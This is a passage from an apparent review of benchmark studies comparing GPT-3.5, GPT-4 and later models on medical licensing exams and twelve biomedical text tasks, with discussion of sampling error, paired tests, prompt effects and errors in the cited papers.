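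The exams also differ in more than language. In *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) estimated how much harder or easier each national exam was for language models than the US one, after adjusting for which models took it. The Iranian exam had the largest drop, with scores almost 15 points lower. This estimate rests on a single study of 200 questions, but that study gave GPT-4 an English translation, so something other than the language of the questions must have made the exam harder.

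A cleaner test of the effect of language is to give a model the same questions in the original language and in English. Liu lists eight studies that did this, three of which tested both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| Exam | Questions | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, English | Gap, original (points) | Gap, English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 56.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 28.0 | 10.0 |
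| Poland | 585 | 54.8% | 60.3% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 24.8 | 19.4 |
| Spain | 182 | 63.2% | 66.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% | 23.6 | 21.4 |

In all three translation studies, the gap between the models is smaller in English, the opposite of what the comparison between countries suggests. The translation studies are better evidence of the effect of language because they keep the questions the same. They indicate that GPT-3.5's scores fell when the questions were in another language, while GPT-4's fell little or not at all.

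The size of the effect is much less certain. The Chinese study found by far the largest change and had the fewest questions. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT in Navigating the Spanish Medical Residency Entrance*, the source of the Spanish results, Guillen-Grima, Guillen-Aguinaga and colleagues (2023) gave both models the 2022 exam for specialist training in blocks of ten questions. With the questions translated, GPT-3.5 answered six more of the 182 correctly and GPT-4 answered two more.

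The Polish study is the largest of the three. In *Evaluation of the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, Rosoł, Gąsior and colleagues (2023) used three editions of the Polish final exam, which has an official English version. They sent each question through the API without added instructions and counted ambiguous answers as wrong. They ran every exam at temperatures 0 and 1, and the table gives the average of the two.

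The runs differed widely, which the averages don't show. At temperature 0, GPT-4's lead was 26.8 points in Polish and 17.4 in English. At temperature 1, where the answers are more random, it was 22.7 points in Polish and 21.4 in English, so language made little difference. Almost all of this change came from GPT-3.5's scores. GPT-3.5 failed all three Polish editions at temperature 0 and passed two of them at temperature 1, with a pass mark of 56%. GPT-4 passed every time, although it mostly scored below the average medical graduate.

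Language affected GPT-3.5's score much more in at least one other case. In a study that tested GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4 on 1,105 questions, Liu reports that the score rose from 36% in the original language to 61% in English. The effect probably depended on the language and the exam, so applying a single correction to all non-English exams would be misleading.

### How far chance can move a gap

In the Chinese study, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fell from 28 points to 10 when the questions were in English. The study used only 100 questions, and a different selection from the same exam could have given quite different figures through sampling error alone.

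If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of n₁ and n₂ questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

For the questions in Chinese, the standard error of the gap is √(0.84 × 0.16/100 + 0.56 × 0.44/100), or about 0.062. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the 28-point gap, from 16 to 40 points. For the questions in English, the standard error is 0.055 and the interval runs from −1 to 21 points. This interval includes zero, so on these figures alone, GPT-4 might have had no advantage in English.

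The gap probably shrank, even though the two intervals overlap. The standard error of the 18-point change is the square root of the sum of the other two standard errors squared, √(0.062² + 0.055²) ≈ 0.083, which gives an interval of about 2 to 34 points. The size of the change is therefore very uncertain. The changes of 2 and 5 points in the Spanish and Polish studies fall inside that interval, so the three studies do not contradict each other.

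Halving a standard error takes four times as many questions. With accuracies like those in English, a study would need about 470 questions to reduce the margin of error to 5 points.

### Why the same questions call for a paired test

The formula above assumes that the two models answered different questions, but in the Chinese study they answered the same ones. So the gap between their scores depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

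McNemar's test uses just those questions. Let b be the number that only GPT-4 answered correctly and c the number that only GPT-3.5 did. The gap is (b − c)/n, and the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the models were equally good, b and c would differ only by chance, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 1 time in 20. The standard error of the gap is √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

The totals for the English questions, 86 right for GPT-4 and 76 for GPT-3.5, are compatible with very different values of b and c. These are the two extremes:

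| | Fewest disagreements | Most disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 76 | 62 |
| Only GPT-4 right (b) | 10 | 24 |
| Only GPT-3.5 right (c) | 0 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 0 |
| McNemar statistic | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| 95% interval for the gap (points) | 4 to 16 | −2 to 22 |

GPT-4's ten-point lead is clearly significant if the two models disagree on as few questions as possible, but it could be chance if they disagree on as many as possible. In the first case, GPT-4 gets everything right that GPT-3.5 does and ten questions more. The true figures lie in between, probably nearer the first column, because the same questions tend to be easy for both models. The test requires the number of disagreements, which a reader can't work out from the two accuracies alone.

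A paper needs to publish only b and c to make it possible. It's even better to publish every answer, as Rosoł and colleagues did in their appendices. They also report how often each model gave the same correct answer in both languages, which is enough to apply McNemar's test to the effect of translation. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 was right only in English on 98 questions and only in Polish on 43. The statistic is 55²/141, or about 21, so GPT-3.5 was almost certainly better in English at that setting. GPT-4 got 467 questions right in each language, including 43 it got right only in Polish and 43 only in English, so its result differed between the languages on 86 questions.

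Guillen-Grima and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare both the models and the languages, and GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in Spanish was highly significant (P < .001). With a smaller difference, the choice of test can determine whether the result is significant. Takeshita, Kawazu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same 149 questions from a Japanese specialist exam in dental radiology. GPT-5 answered 114 correctly and GPT-4 answered 101. Treating these as separate samples gives a P value of about .09, but McNemar's test gave .049, just under the usual significance threshold of .05.

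### Step 3 questions: 1,840 for one model and 229 for the other

In *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*, the study of AMBOSS questions, GPT-4 answered only 229 of the questions that GPT-3.5 did, because ChatGPT limited users to 25 GPT-4 entries every three hours. The paper does not give GPT-3.5's score on those 229 questions, which would have allowed a paired comparison without further testing.

According to the methods section, the researchers removed 229 questions with images from an original 2,069. GPT-4's subset happens to be the same size, so the abstract's mention of "including" 229 image-based questions might wrongly suggest that these were the ones GPT-4 answered.

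The subset may have been easier. The paper states that the two sets matched in content and difficulty by AMBOSS's own ratings, but the topics were not in the same proportions. The most common topic was the nervous system for GPT-3.5 and behavioural health for GPT-4. This makes little difference, because GPT-3.5's accuracy varied only between about 52% and 64% across topics. Reweighting its topic scores to the mix of the 201 GPT-4 questions that the paper breaks down by topic changes its overall accuracy from 56.9% to 56.5%. An imbalance in difficulty within topics could matter more, and the paper doesn't provide the data to rule it out. If the sets were equally hard, the 28-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points.

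The unequal numbers of questions also affect a claim about long questions. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on longer ones, with a correlation of −0.069 between length and correctness, and the paper found no such relationship for GPT-4. Liu cites this result among others as evidence that only GPT-3.5 struggled with long texts. But that correlation is tiny, and it reached significance because GPT-3.5 had 1,840 questions. With GPT-4's 229, chance alone produces correlations of about that size, so the study could not have detected the same weakness in GPT-4.

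### Do the later reviews agree?

Three later reviews also report separate figures for the two models on licensing exams, and the gap in each is between 21 and 26 points.

| Review | Studies | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap (points) | Studies shared with Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 45 | 81% | 58% | 23 | – |
| Jaleel | 53 | 81.8% | 60.8% | 21 | 21 |
| Nouri and colleagues | 36 | 81% | 60% | 21 | 20 |
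| Kasagga and colleagues | 41 | 82.7% | 56.3% | 26 | 23 |

The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than half of the studies in two of them are also in Liu's. Any weakness in the shared studies, such as an unequal set of questions, affects every review that includes them. *Performance of ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in national licensing examinations* (Jin, Lee and Kim, 2024) also covers exams in pharmacy, dentistry and nursing, so an overall average from that review would not measure quite the same thing.

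The reviews also contain errors. Jaleel's abstract gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on licensing exams as 60.8%, but the main text gives it as 57.7% and uses 60.8% for exams taken during specialist training. The abstract is probably right, because the 60.8% comes from 13 studies and the 57.7% from 34, and the review's table lists only about 13 studies of GPT-3.5 on licensing exams. If the main text were right, the gap between the two models would be 24 points. The total number of studies is also unclear, since the review gives both 53 and 66.

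Nouri and colleagues list an accuracy of 60% for GPT-3.5 in a study of the Chinese exam. Jaleel reports an average of 53% for the same study, below the 60% pass mark. Nouri and colleagues may have copied the pass mark instead of the score. One such error would hardly change an average over 23 results, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the original paper before quoting a single result from a review.

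The same review's breakdown by language needs even more care because it pools all models together. Accuracy is 62% in Polish and 77% in German, but Polish looks harder partly because four of its six results come from GPT-3.5, the weaker model, compared with two of the five German results. In the study by Rosoł and colleagues, GPT-4 scored almost 80% in Polish.

Kasagga and colleagues addressed the differences between exams most directly by adding a network meta-analysis, which starts from the differences between models within each study. It then estimates the difference between two models that no study compared directly by using other models that both were compared with. If A beats B by 10 points in some studies and B beats C by 5 in others, the estimate for A over C is 15. The network included 21 direct comparisons of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the estimated gap between them was 22.6 points,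 with a 95% interval of 20.4 to 24.8.

That is almost 4 points less than the 26.4 points between the review's two pooled accuracies. Comparing different exams therefore made GPT-4's lead look larger in this collection, but would have made it look smaller in the table from Nouri and colleagues. Both collections give a gap close to 23 points when the comparison stays within studies, and this is the best available estimate of the average gap. It is a poor predictor of the gap on a single exam, because even after Kasagga and colleagues accounted for the model and the exam, 88% of the remaining variation came from something other than chance.

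Jaleel also measured GPT-4's advantage within studies, but as a ratio. GPT-4 was 1.42 times as likely as GPT-3.5 to answer correctly on licensing exams, and 1.31 times as likely on exams for doctors in specialist training. The advantage was smaller on the specialist exams mainly because GPT-4's pooled accuracy was lower there, at 72% compared with 82% on licensing exams.

### Newer models on the same exams

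Later models have overtaken GPT-4 on these exams. In the review by Kasagga and colleagues, which covers studies up to June 2025, GPT-4o had a pooled accuracy of 89.4% in 12 evaluations. OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 95.4%, so its error rate was about a quarter of GPT-4's. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached 92.0%.

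The ranking of the top two models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, has the same problem as the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Each was evaluated only twice. Both of o1's evaluations used the US exam, while one of DeepSeek-R1's used the Chinese exam, on which models generally scored about 8 points lower. o1's apparent lead disappeared once the reviewers adjusted for the exam, which put DeepSeek-R1 12.7 points ahead of GPT-4 and o1 12.1 points ahead.

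Researchers have since tested newer models. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*, for instance, tested two of OpenAI's 2024 models on the Spanish exam. Those models are also old by late 2026. Scores are already around 95%, so multiple-choice licensing exams leave little room to distinguish newer models.

Harder specialist exams still leave room for improvement. On the dental radiology questions, GPT-3.5 scored 40.3%, GPT-4 67.8% and GPT-5 76.5%. The pass mark was 70%, which GPT-3.5 missed in all three years of the exam, GPT-4 reached in one, and GPT-5 reached in all three. The 27-point gap between the two older models is close to the gaps on licensing exams. However, the official answers are secret, so Takeshita and colleagues had to use a key agreed on by four specialists.

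GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4 came mostly from the 41 questions that asked for two answers, where it scored 78% and GPT-4 scored 51%. Both models scored 82.7% on the 81 questions with a single right answer. GPT-4 got almost twice as many of those single-answer questions right as GPT-3.5, but on the two-answer questions it got only 21 right, against 19 for GPT-3.5.

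## Twelve biomedical text benchmarks: where the difference shrinks or reverses

GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by an average of about 23 points on licensing exams. But people who work with medical text mostly have other tasks, such as finding every drug named in thousands of papers or sorting new articles by topic. Chen and colleagues tested both models on 12 public datasets covering six kinds of task, and GPT-4's average lead was only 7.5 points. It led by 17 to 22 points on four datasets and by almost 10 on a fifth. On the other seven, the difference was less than 4 points, and GPT-3.5 scored higher on three of those.

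### The six tasks and the zero-shot scores

| Task | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | BC5CDR-chemical, NCBI-disease | Find "aspirin" or "asthma" in "aspirin can trigger asthma" |
| Relation extraction | ChemProt, DDI2013 | Choose the type of interaction between two drugs in a sentence |
| Document classification | HoC, LitCovid | Label an abstract about a COVID-19 drug trial "Treatment" |
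| Question answering | MedQA, PubMedQA | Choose the most likely diagnosis from five options |
| Summarization | PubMed, MS^2 | Write the abstract of a full article |
| Simplification | Cochrane, PLOS | Turn "myocardial infarction" into "heart attack" |

DDI2013 covers interactions between drugs, and ChemProt covers interactions between chemicals and proteins. In HoC, the model sorts cancer abstracts by ten "hallmarks of cancer", such as resisting cell death. In MS^2, the hardest of the writing sets, the model receives a collection of studies and writes the abstract of the systematic review that cites them.

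Both models were June 2023 snapshots and received the same prompts. The GPT-3.5 snapshot was gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613, which accepts longer inputs than the standard release. The next table gives the zero-shot scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with gaps calculated before rounding. Its last column shows the best published score of a fine-tuned baseline, a smaller model trained on labelled examples of the task.

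| Dataset | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap | Fine-tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR-chemical | F1 | 62.7 | 79.9 | +17.2 | 95.0 |
| NCBI-disease | F1 | 40.6 | 58.3 | +17.7 | 90.9 |
| ChemProt | macro F1 | 13.5 | 32.5 | +19.1 | 73.4 |
| DDI2013 | macro F1 | 20.0 | 29.7 | +9.6 | 79.2 |
| HoC | macro F1 | 67.2 | 71.1 | +3.9 | 88.8 |
| LitCovid | macro F1 | 59.7 | 58.8 | −0.8 | 89.2 |
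| MedQA, five options | accuracy | 49.9 | 71.6 | +21.7 | 42.0 |
| PubMedQA | accuracy | 65.6 | 62.8 | −2.8 | 73.4 |
| PubMed summaries | ROUGE-L | 22.7 | 24.2 | +1.5 | 43.2 |
| MS^2 | ROUGE-L | 8.9 | 12.2 | +3.4 | 20.8 |
| Cochrane | ROUGE-L | 23.7 | 23.8 | +0.1 | 44.8 |
| PLOS | ROUGE-L | 23.2 | 22.5 | −0.7 | 43.7 |
| Average | mixed | 38.1 | 45.6 | +7.5 | 65.4 |

The MedQA gap is 8 points smaller than the one Nori and colleagues found on the same questions. GPT-3.5 scored higher here and GPT-4 scored slightly lower. This evaluation used a different prompt and probably a different GPT-3.5 model.

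Some of the small gaps may be due to chance. GPT-3.5's lead on PubMedQA is based on 500 questions and is well within the margin of error of about 6 points. HoC has only 315 test documents, so GPT-4's 4-point lead there is also uncertain.

Chen and colleagues mark some scores as significantly better than the rest, but their test is hard to rely on. They drew 30 test items at random, calculated each model's score on them, repeated this 100 times, and compared one model's 100 scores with another's. The P value then depends on how many repetitions the researchers choose, and with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes significant.

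### Does GPT-4's lead come from reasoning?

Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4's overall lead largely to its reasoning ability. They write that GPT-4 was 20% to 30% more accurate than GPT-3.5 on question answering and that the difference was much smaller on other tasks. They say entity and relation extraction need little reasoning.

The zero-shot scores do not fit this account well. GPT-4 led by 17 or 18 points on both entity sets and by 19 on ChemProt, not far from its 22-point lead on MedQA. Relation extraction arguably takes some reasoning, since the model has to work out from a dense sentence whether a chemical blocks a protein or activates it. That is harder to argue for spotting the names of chemicals, yet GPT-4 improved most on this task when the gain is measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. It closed 46% of that distance, compared with 43% on MedQA.

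The errors in disease extraction suggest another explanation. The test set contains 960 disease mentions, and no language model tested without fine-tuning got more than 512 exactly right. GPT-4 returned the fewest wrong items but was otherwise similar to GPT-3.5, so its higher F1 came mostly from precision. If both models had found exactly 500 of the mentions, their F1 scores would imply that GPT-4 returned about 760 items in total and GPT-3.5 about 1,500.

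GPT-4 may simply have been better at applying the prompt's instructions about what to extract. One solved example cut the gap on both entity sets to about 12 points, which suggests that GPT-3.5 scored lower partly because it lacked information about what the annotators wanted.

It is unclear how many of the errors were near misses, where the model found the disease but returned a few words too many or too few. The study counts these "boundary issues" separately, but the categories overlap. For each model with published counts, the correct and "missing" mentions add up to exactly 960, so a disease found with the wrong boundaries must also count as missing. BioBERT, a fine-tuned model that the team ran for comparison, had 863 correct mentions, 111 wrong ones and 97 missing ones. Those counts give its F1 of 0.89, and adding its 269 boundary issues as further errors would lower that score, so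 the team must have counted them by some other rule.

Unusable replies explain little of the gap. On ChemProt, Chen and colleagues found a small number of them from GPT-3.5 and none from GPT-4. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, *A systematic evaluation of large language models for biomedical natural language processing* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023), reports that over 30% of responses on one dataset were hallucinated. But those responses came from LLaMA 2 13B, which failed in this way on 102 of the 315 cancer abstracts. A reply counted as hallucinated if it did not address the task, for example because it asked the user for the list of topics.

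### Fine-tuned models were still ahead on most tasks

The fine-tuned baselines averaged 0.65, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4 zero-shot, and they beat both GPT models on 10 of the 12 datasets, whether or not the prompt included examples. The exceptions were MedQA and, when GPT-4 was given five examples, PubMedQA. GPT-4's best average was 0.49. The published paper's introduction gives 0.51 as the best average without fine-tuning, but in the results table that figure is for a fine-tuned LLaMA 2.

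Most of these baselines build on BERT or BART, two older and much smaller language models. The baseline for disease names could learn from 5,424 training items labelled by the annotators who also made the answer key, and its developers added many more automatically labelled examples. A model trained this way also learns the annotators' habits, such as whether to include an adjective in a disease name. GPT-4 had only a written description of the task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such datasets suit fine-tuned models and may be unfair to general ones. They also took most of the baseline scores from other papers without rerunning the models.

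The team tested LLaMA 2 13B both with and without fine-tuning, which allows a more direct comparison. Fine-tuning raised its score on disease names from 22 to 87, compared with GPT-4's 58, and on drug interactions from 13 to 62, about twice GPT-4's score. On MedQA, fine-tuning on about 10,000 questions raised its score only from 25% to 45%, while GPT-4 scored 72% without any examples.

This supports the authors' view better than the gap between the two GPT models does. A few thousand labelled examples were enough for a small model to outperform GPT-4 at extraction, while exam questions required something the examples did not supply. That could be reasoning, but it could equally be medical knowledge from GPT-4's much larger training, and the benchmark cannot be used to separate the two.

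In *Bioinformatics and biomedical informatics with ChatGPT*, a review of work from the chatbot's first year, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report that other early studies also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than specialised models on most text-mining tasks. But the review also cites evidence that when labelled training examples were scarce, GPT-3.5 and similar models beat fine-tuned models without being given any examples. Such shortages are common in medicine because labelling takes experts' time.

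### Why the average gap means little

The 7.5-point gap is a macro-average, which gives each dataset the same weight whatever its size or scoring method. Two of the 12 scores are accuracies, six are F1 scores and four are ROUGE-L scores, so their average of 45.6 is not a percentage of any single quantity.

Models' scores also vary much more on some of the three measures than on others. On the Cochrane simplifications, LLaMA 2 13B scored 20.8, GPT-3.5 23.7 and GPT-4 23.8. On MedQA, the same three models ranged from 25 to 72. The writing datasets therefore make up a third of the average but add almost nothing to GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. Without them, the lead would be 10.7 points. Replacing them with four more exam sets with gaps like MedQA's would make it 14.4 points.

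### What two doctors thought of the summaries

A more basic problem with ROUGE-L is that it may not measure quality. The fine-tuned BART model's summaries scored 43 and GPT-4's scored 24, but the two residents who graded summaries of 50 articles only partly agreed with these scores. The table shows their average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
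| Fine-tuned BART | 4.76 | 4.02 | 4.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.79 | 3.61 | 4.66 |
| GPT-4 | 4.83 | 3.57 | 4.73 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 3.42 | 2.20 | 2.53 |

The GPT models' summaries were about as accurate as BART's and easier to read, but they left out more. BART had trained on about 117,000 articles paired with their abstracts, so it probably learned to write in the wording and structure of an abstract, which raises ROUGE-L scores. BART's summaries really were more complete, though, so ROUGE-L was not entirely misleading. Two other automatic measures, BERTScore and BARTScore, also favoured BART.

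GPT-3.5's readability rating of 4.66 comes from the text of the paper. The paper's table has 3.57, as does the table in the earlier version, but that figure cannot be right. If GPT-3.5 had averaged 3.57, GPT-4's ratings would total 58 points more over the 50 summaries. GPT-4 was rated more readable on only 13 of them, and on a scale of 1 to 5 it could gain at most 4 points on each, or 52 in total. The 3.57 may have been copied from GPT-4's completeness score, which is also 3.57.

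Most comparisons between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were ties. GPT-4 won 4 and lost 1 on accuracy, won 17 and lost 13 on completeness, and won 13 and lost 6 on readability. A sign test, which ignores ties, gives a P value of about .17 for readability and higher values for the other two, so none of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-4's average completeness score was slightly lower than GPT-3.5's although it won more often, so its losses must have been larger on average than its wins.

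The raters preferred GPT-4 to BART for readability on 34 summaries and BART to GPT-4 on one, so the ties were not simply a result of raters giving everything the same score. For PubMed summaries, both ROUGE-L and the human ratings suggest that GPT-4 was little or no better than GPT-3.5. No one rated the simplified texts, so the near-zero gaps there could mean that the two models wrote equally well or that ROUGE-L missed a difference.

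### Paying 60 to 100 times more

GPT-4 cost 60 to 100 times as much as GPT-3.5 at the prices Chen and colleagues used. With five examples in the prompt, processing 100 sentences cost about $2 with GPT-4 and $0.03 with GPT-3.5. For 100 abstracts, the costs were about $10 and $0.16.

Summaries were the most expensive because the input is a whole article, which required a more expensive version of GPT-4 with a larger input limit. Running all 6,658 test articles with five examples cost about $5,600 with GPT-4 and $48 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 0.2 points higher on ROUGE-L, whereas its accuracy on MedQA was over 20 points higher than GPT-3.5's.

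The team therefore recommends GPT-4 as the first choice only for question answering. They suggest starting with GPT-3.5 for summarization, simplification and document classification, and they prefer a fine-tuned BERT model for extraction. GPT-4's large lead over GPT-3.5 in extraction had little practical value for anyone with enough labelled data, because the fine-tuned model did better than either.

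### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same benchmark

Chen and colleagues published their prompts and datasets, so others could test later models on them. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, used them to test GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), and reused the earlier scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-5 is no longer current, but the results show which of GPT-4's weaknesses were gone in the next generation.

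GPT-5 answered 95.6% of MedQA's exam questions correctly and GPT-4o 88.8%, leaving little room for improvement. On MedXpertQA, which has harder, expert-level questions, GPT-5 scored 54.8% and GPT-4o 26.0%. Cost also became less of an obstacle, at about $0.72 per 100 questions for GPT-5.

Progress on the other tasks was uneven. The next table compares five-shot scores on the same 0 to 100 scale. The GPT-4 scores come from Chen and colleagues, and the GPT-5 scores for the two summarization sets are approximate.

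| Dataset | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Fine-tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR-chemical | 79.8 | 87.4 | 95.0 |
| NCBI-disease | 63.9 | 69.1 | 90.9 |
| ChemProt | 37.6 | 61.6 | 73.4 |
| HoC | 71.0 | 77.0 | 88.8 |
| LitCovid | 60.8 | 66.1 | 89.2 |
| PubMed summaries | 24.4 | 21 | 43.2 |
| MS^2 | 12.2 | 8 | 20.8 |
| Cochrane | 24.7 | 21.2 | 44.8 |
| PLOS | 24.1 | 22.1 | 43.7 |

On drug interactions, the one benchmark missing from this table, GPT-4o scored 78.7 with five examples. That score is level with the fine-tuned baseline's, 46 points above GPT-4's and higher than GPT-5's.

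GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 much more in relation extraction than in disease name extraction. It gained 24 points on ChemProt, where the model picks from a fixed list of relations. On disease names, where it has to return the exact words that annotators marked, it gained 5 points and stayed more than 20 points below the baseline. Hou and colleagues recommend specialised or combined systems for work that depends on exact boundaries.

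Their comparison on PLOS simplification needs correcting. They report that GPT-4 with five examples beat the fine-tuned baseline, but the score they give is about twice the 0.241 in Chen and colleagues' table. Their score matches GPT-4's average over all 12 datasets, so it is probably a copying error. The error also seems to have raised GPT-4's average over their ten datasets, which they report as 0.455. The original scores give 0.431, so GPT-5's lead on that average is 7 points instead of 5.

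GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4 on all four writing sets. Hou and colleagues note that its summaries were generally shorter than the reference abstracts, which lowers recall and therefore ROUGE-L. They did not have people grade the texts, and the ratings of BART and GPT-4 suggest that lower ROUGE-L scores alone don't show that GPT-5 wrote worse summaries.

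## One benchmark, several gaps: the effect of the prompt

PubMedQA is one of the three datasets on which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 in the zero-shot tests by Chen and colleagues. GPT-4 led by 25 points when the prompt included one solved example and by 7 when it included five. The questions, model snapshots and scoring rule stayed the same.

### PubMedQA with no, one and five examples

Nori and colleagues also ran both models on the 500 test questions, so there are five pairs of scores to compare.

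| Study | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | none | 65.6% | 62.8% | −2.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | one, the same for every question | 46.0% | 71.0% | +25.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | five, the same for every question | 69.2% | 75.8% | +6.6 |
| Nori and colleagues | none | 71.6% | 75.2% | +3.6 |
| Nori and colleagues | five, new ones for each question | 60.2% | 74.4% | +14.2 |

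GPT-3.5's score varied by 26 points across these tests and GPT-4's by 13. Five examples helped GPT-3.5 in one study and hurt it in the other, so a reader cannot predict their effect from the label "five-shot" alone.

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed by 28 points from Chen and colleagues' zero-shot test to their one-shot test. That change has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the choice of questions can't explain it. The choice of example might, because the team drew one example at random from the training data and put it before all 500 questions. A different example might have given GPT-3.5 a much better result.

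On the 11 datasets other than PubMedQA, adding one example never lowered GPT-3.5's score by more than a point, and it raised the score by about 8 points on both entity sets. GPT-4's average lead grew from 7.5 points zero-shot to 9.0 one-shot only because of PubMedQA. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks from 8.4 points to 7.6.

### How an example can help one model and hurt another

Neither team explains why GPT-3.5 did worse with examples. The possible reasons are conjecture, but some fit the scores better than others.

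GPT-4 may have needed an example to show it what form the answer should take. In a pilot version of their study, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave no usable answer to 14 of 200 PubMedQA questions when the prompt had no examples. In one case, it returned a reworded question instead of yes, no or maybe. If the later snapshot failed as often and one example prevented these failures, that would account for about 5 of the 8 points that GPT-4 gained. The other study supports this explanation. Nori and colleagues restricted the models to valid answer letters, and GPT-4 scored about 75% with or without examples.

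Format is a less likely reason for GPT-3.5's losses. In the pilot, 94 of its 200 one-shot replies on the ChemProt relation set came in a mixture of four odd formats, one of which began with "Example-2", apparently in imitation of the prompt. But in the full study the team gave credit for correct answers in unexpected formats. And in the tests by Nori and colleagues, where every reply was a valid letter, GPT-3.5 still lost 11 points when the prompt included examples.

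GPT-3.5 may instead have copied the example's answer. A language model continues the text it receives, and an answer that has just appeared in the same position can become more likely to appear again. If the one example had the answer "no", a model with this tendency would answer "no" too often across the 500 questions. Five examples with a mix of answers would weaken the bias toward any one answer, which could explain why GPT-3.5 recovered to 69%. LLaMA 2 13B showed the same pattern, scoring 55% with no examples, 27% with one and 60% with five. A score of 27% is below chance, which suggests a systematic error or many unusable replies.

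Copying would be especially harmful to the score if the example's answer was "maybe". If "maybe" were right for only 50 of the 500 questions, a model that gave this answer 200 times would be wrong at least 150 times. GPT-3.5 sometimes chose "maybe" without any example to copy, as in a pilot reply where it added that the study did not answer the question directly. Chen and colleagues published their examples, so anyone can look up the answer in the one they used. Counting how often GPT-3.5 gave each answer with and without the example would test the copying explanation.

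Prompt length is another possible cause. A PubMedQA prompt with five full examples contains six abstracts, and the model has to answer about the last one. GPT-3.5 may have confused them, which would fit its drop in the tests by Nori and colleagues, but not its recovery with five examples in the other study.

GPT-4's score hardly depended on which examples it received. When Chen and colleagues used the training questions most similar to each test question as examples, GPT-4 scored 72% with one example and 75% with five, close to its scores with fixed examples. In a comparison by Nori and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 74.4% with random examples and 74.0% with examples that a panel of clinicians had picked for an earlier study. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the difference was at most one point. They write that the differences were also negligible for GPT-3.5, but they don't give its scores for this comparison.

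### MedQA in two laboratories

The gap on MedQA depended much less on the number of examples. On the five-option version, Nori and colleagues found a gap of 30.1 points with no examples and 31.6 with five. Chen and colleagues found a gap of 21.7 points with no examples, 22.8 with one and 24.4 with five.

The difference between the laboratories is larger. On the same test with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered about 67 more questions correctly in Chen and colleagues' tests than in the earlier ones, and GPT-4 answered about 40 fewer correctly.

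Chen and colleagues let the models write freely, which may have helped GPT-3.5 work through a question, while Nori and colleagues allowed only a single letter. Free writing also let the models give no answer, and both left a few MedQA questions unanswered. The two laboratories used different releases of GPT-4 and probably of GPT-3.5. The published scores don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

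Chen and colleagues call their results consistent with the earlier ones. Both sets of results show that GPT-4 was far better, but the gap was 22 points in one set-up and 30 in the other.

### The pilot study: 29 or 63 for the same chemicals

The full study and the pilot, which the same team posted in May 2023, differ even more on extracting chemical names. GPT-3.5's zero-shot F1 on BC5CDR-chemical was 63 in the full study and 29 in the pilot. The two sets of scores lead to very different conclusions about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

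| Dataset and prompt | GPT-3.5, pilot | GPT-4, pilot | Gap, pilot | GPT-3.5, full study | GPT-4, full study | Gap, full study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, zero-shot | 29.3 | 74.4 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 79.9 | 17.2 |
| Chemicals, one-shot | 18.0 | 82.1 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 83.3 | 11.9 |
| Diseases, zero-shot | 24.1 | 56.7 | 32.7 | 40.6 | 58.3 | 17.7 |
| Diseases, one-shot | 12.7 | 48.4 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 59.9 | 11.7 |

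Most of the change came from GPT-3.5. With one example in the prompt, its score on chemicals rose by 53 points between the two versions, while GPT-4's rose by about one point. Adding one example lowered GPT-3.5's score on both datasets in the pilot but raised it on both in the full study.

At least three things changed between the versions. The pilot used only 200 items from each dataset, to save money on GPT-4, while the full study used the complete test sets. The model snapshots changed from March to June 2023. The pilot also used one prompt template for all tasks, though the team acknowledged that prompts designed for each task might do better, and the later template added guidance on each label.

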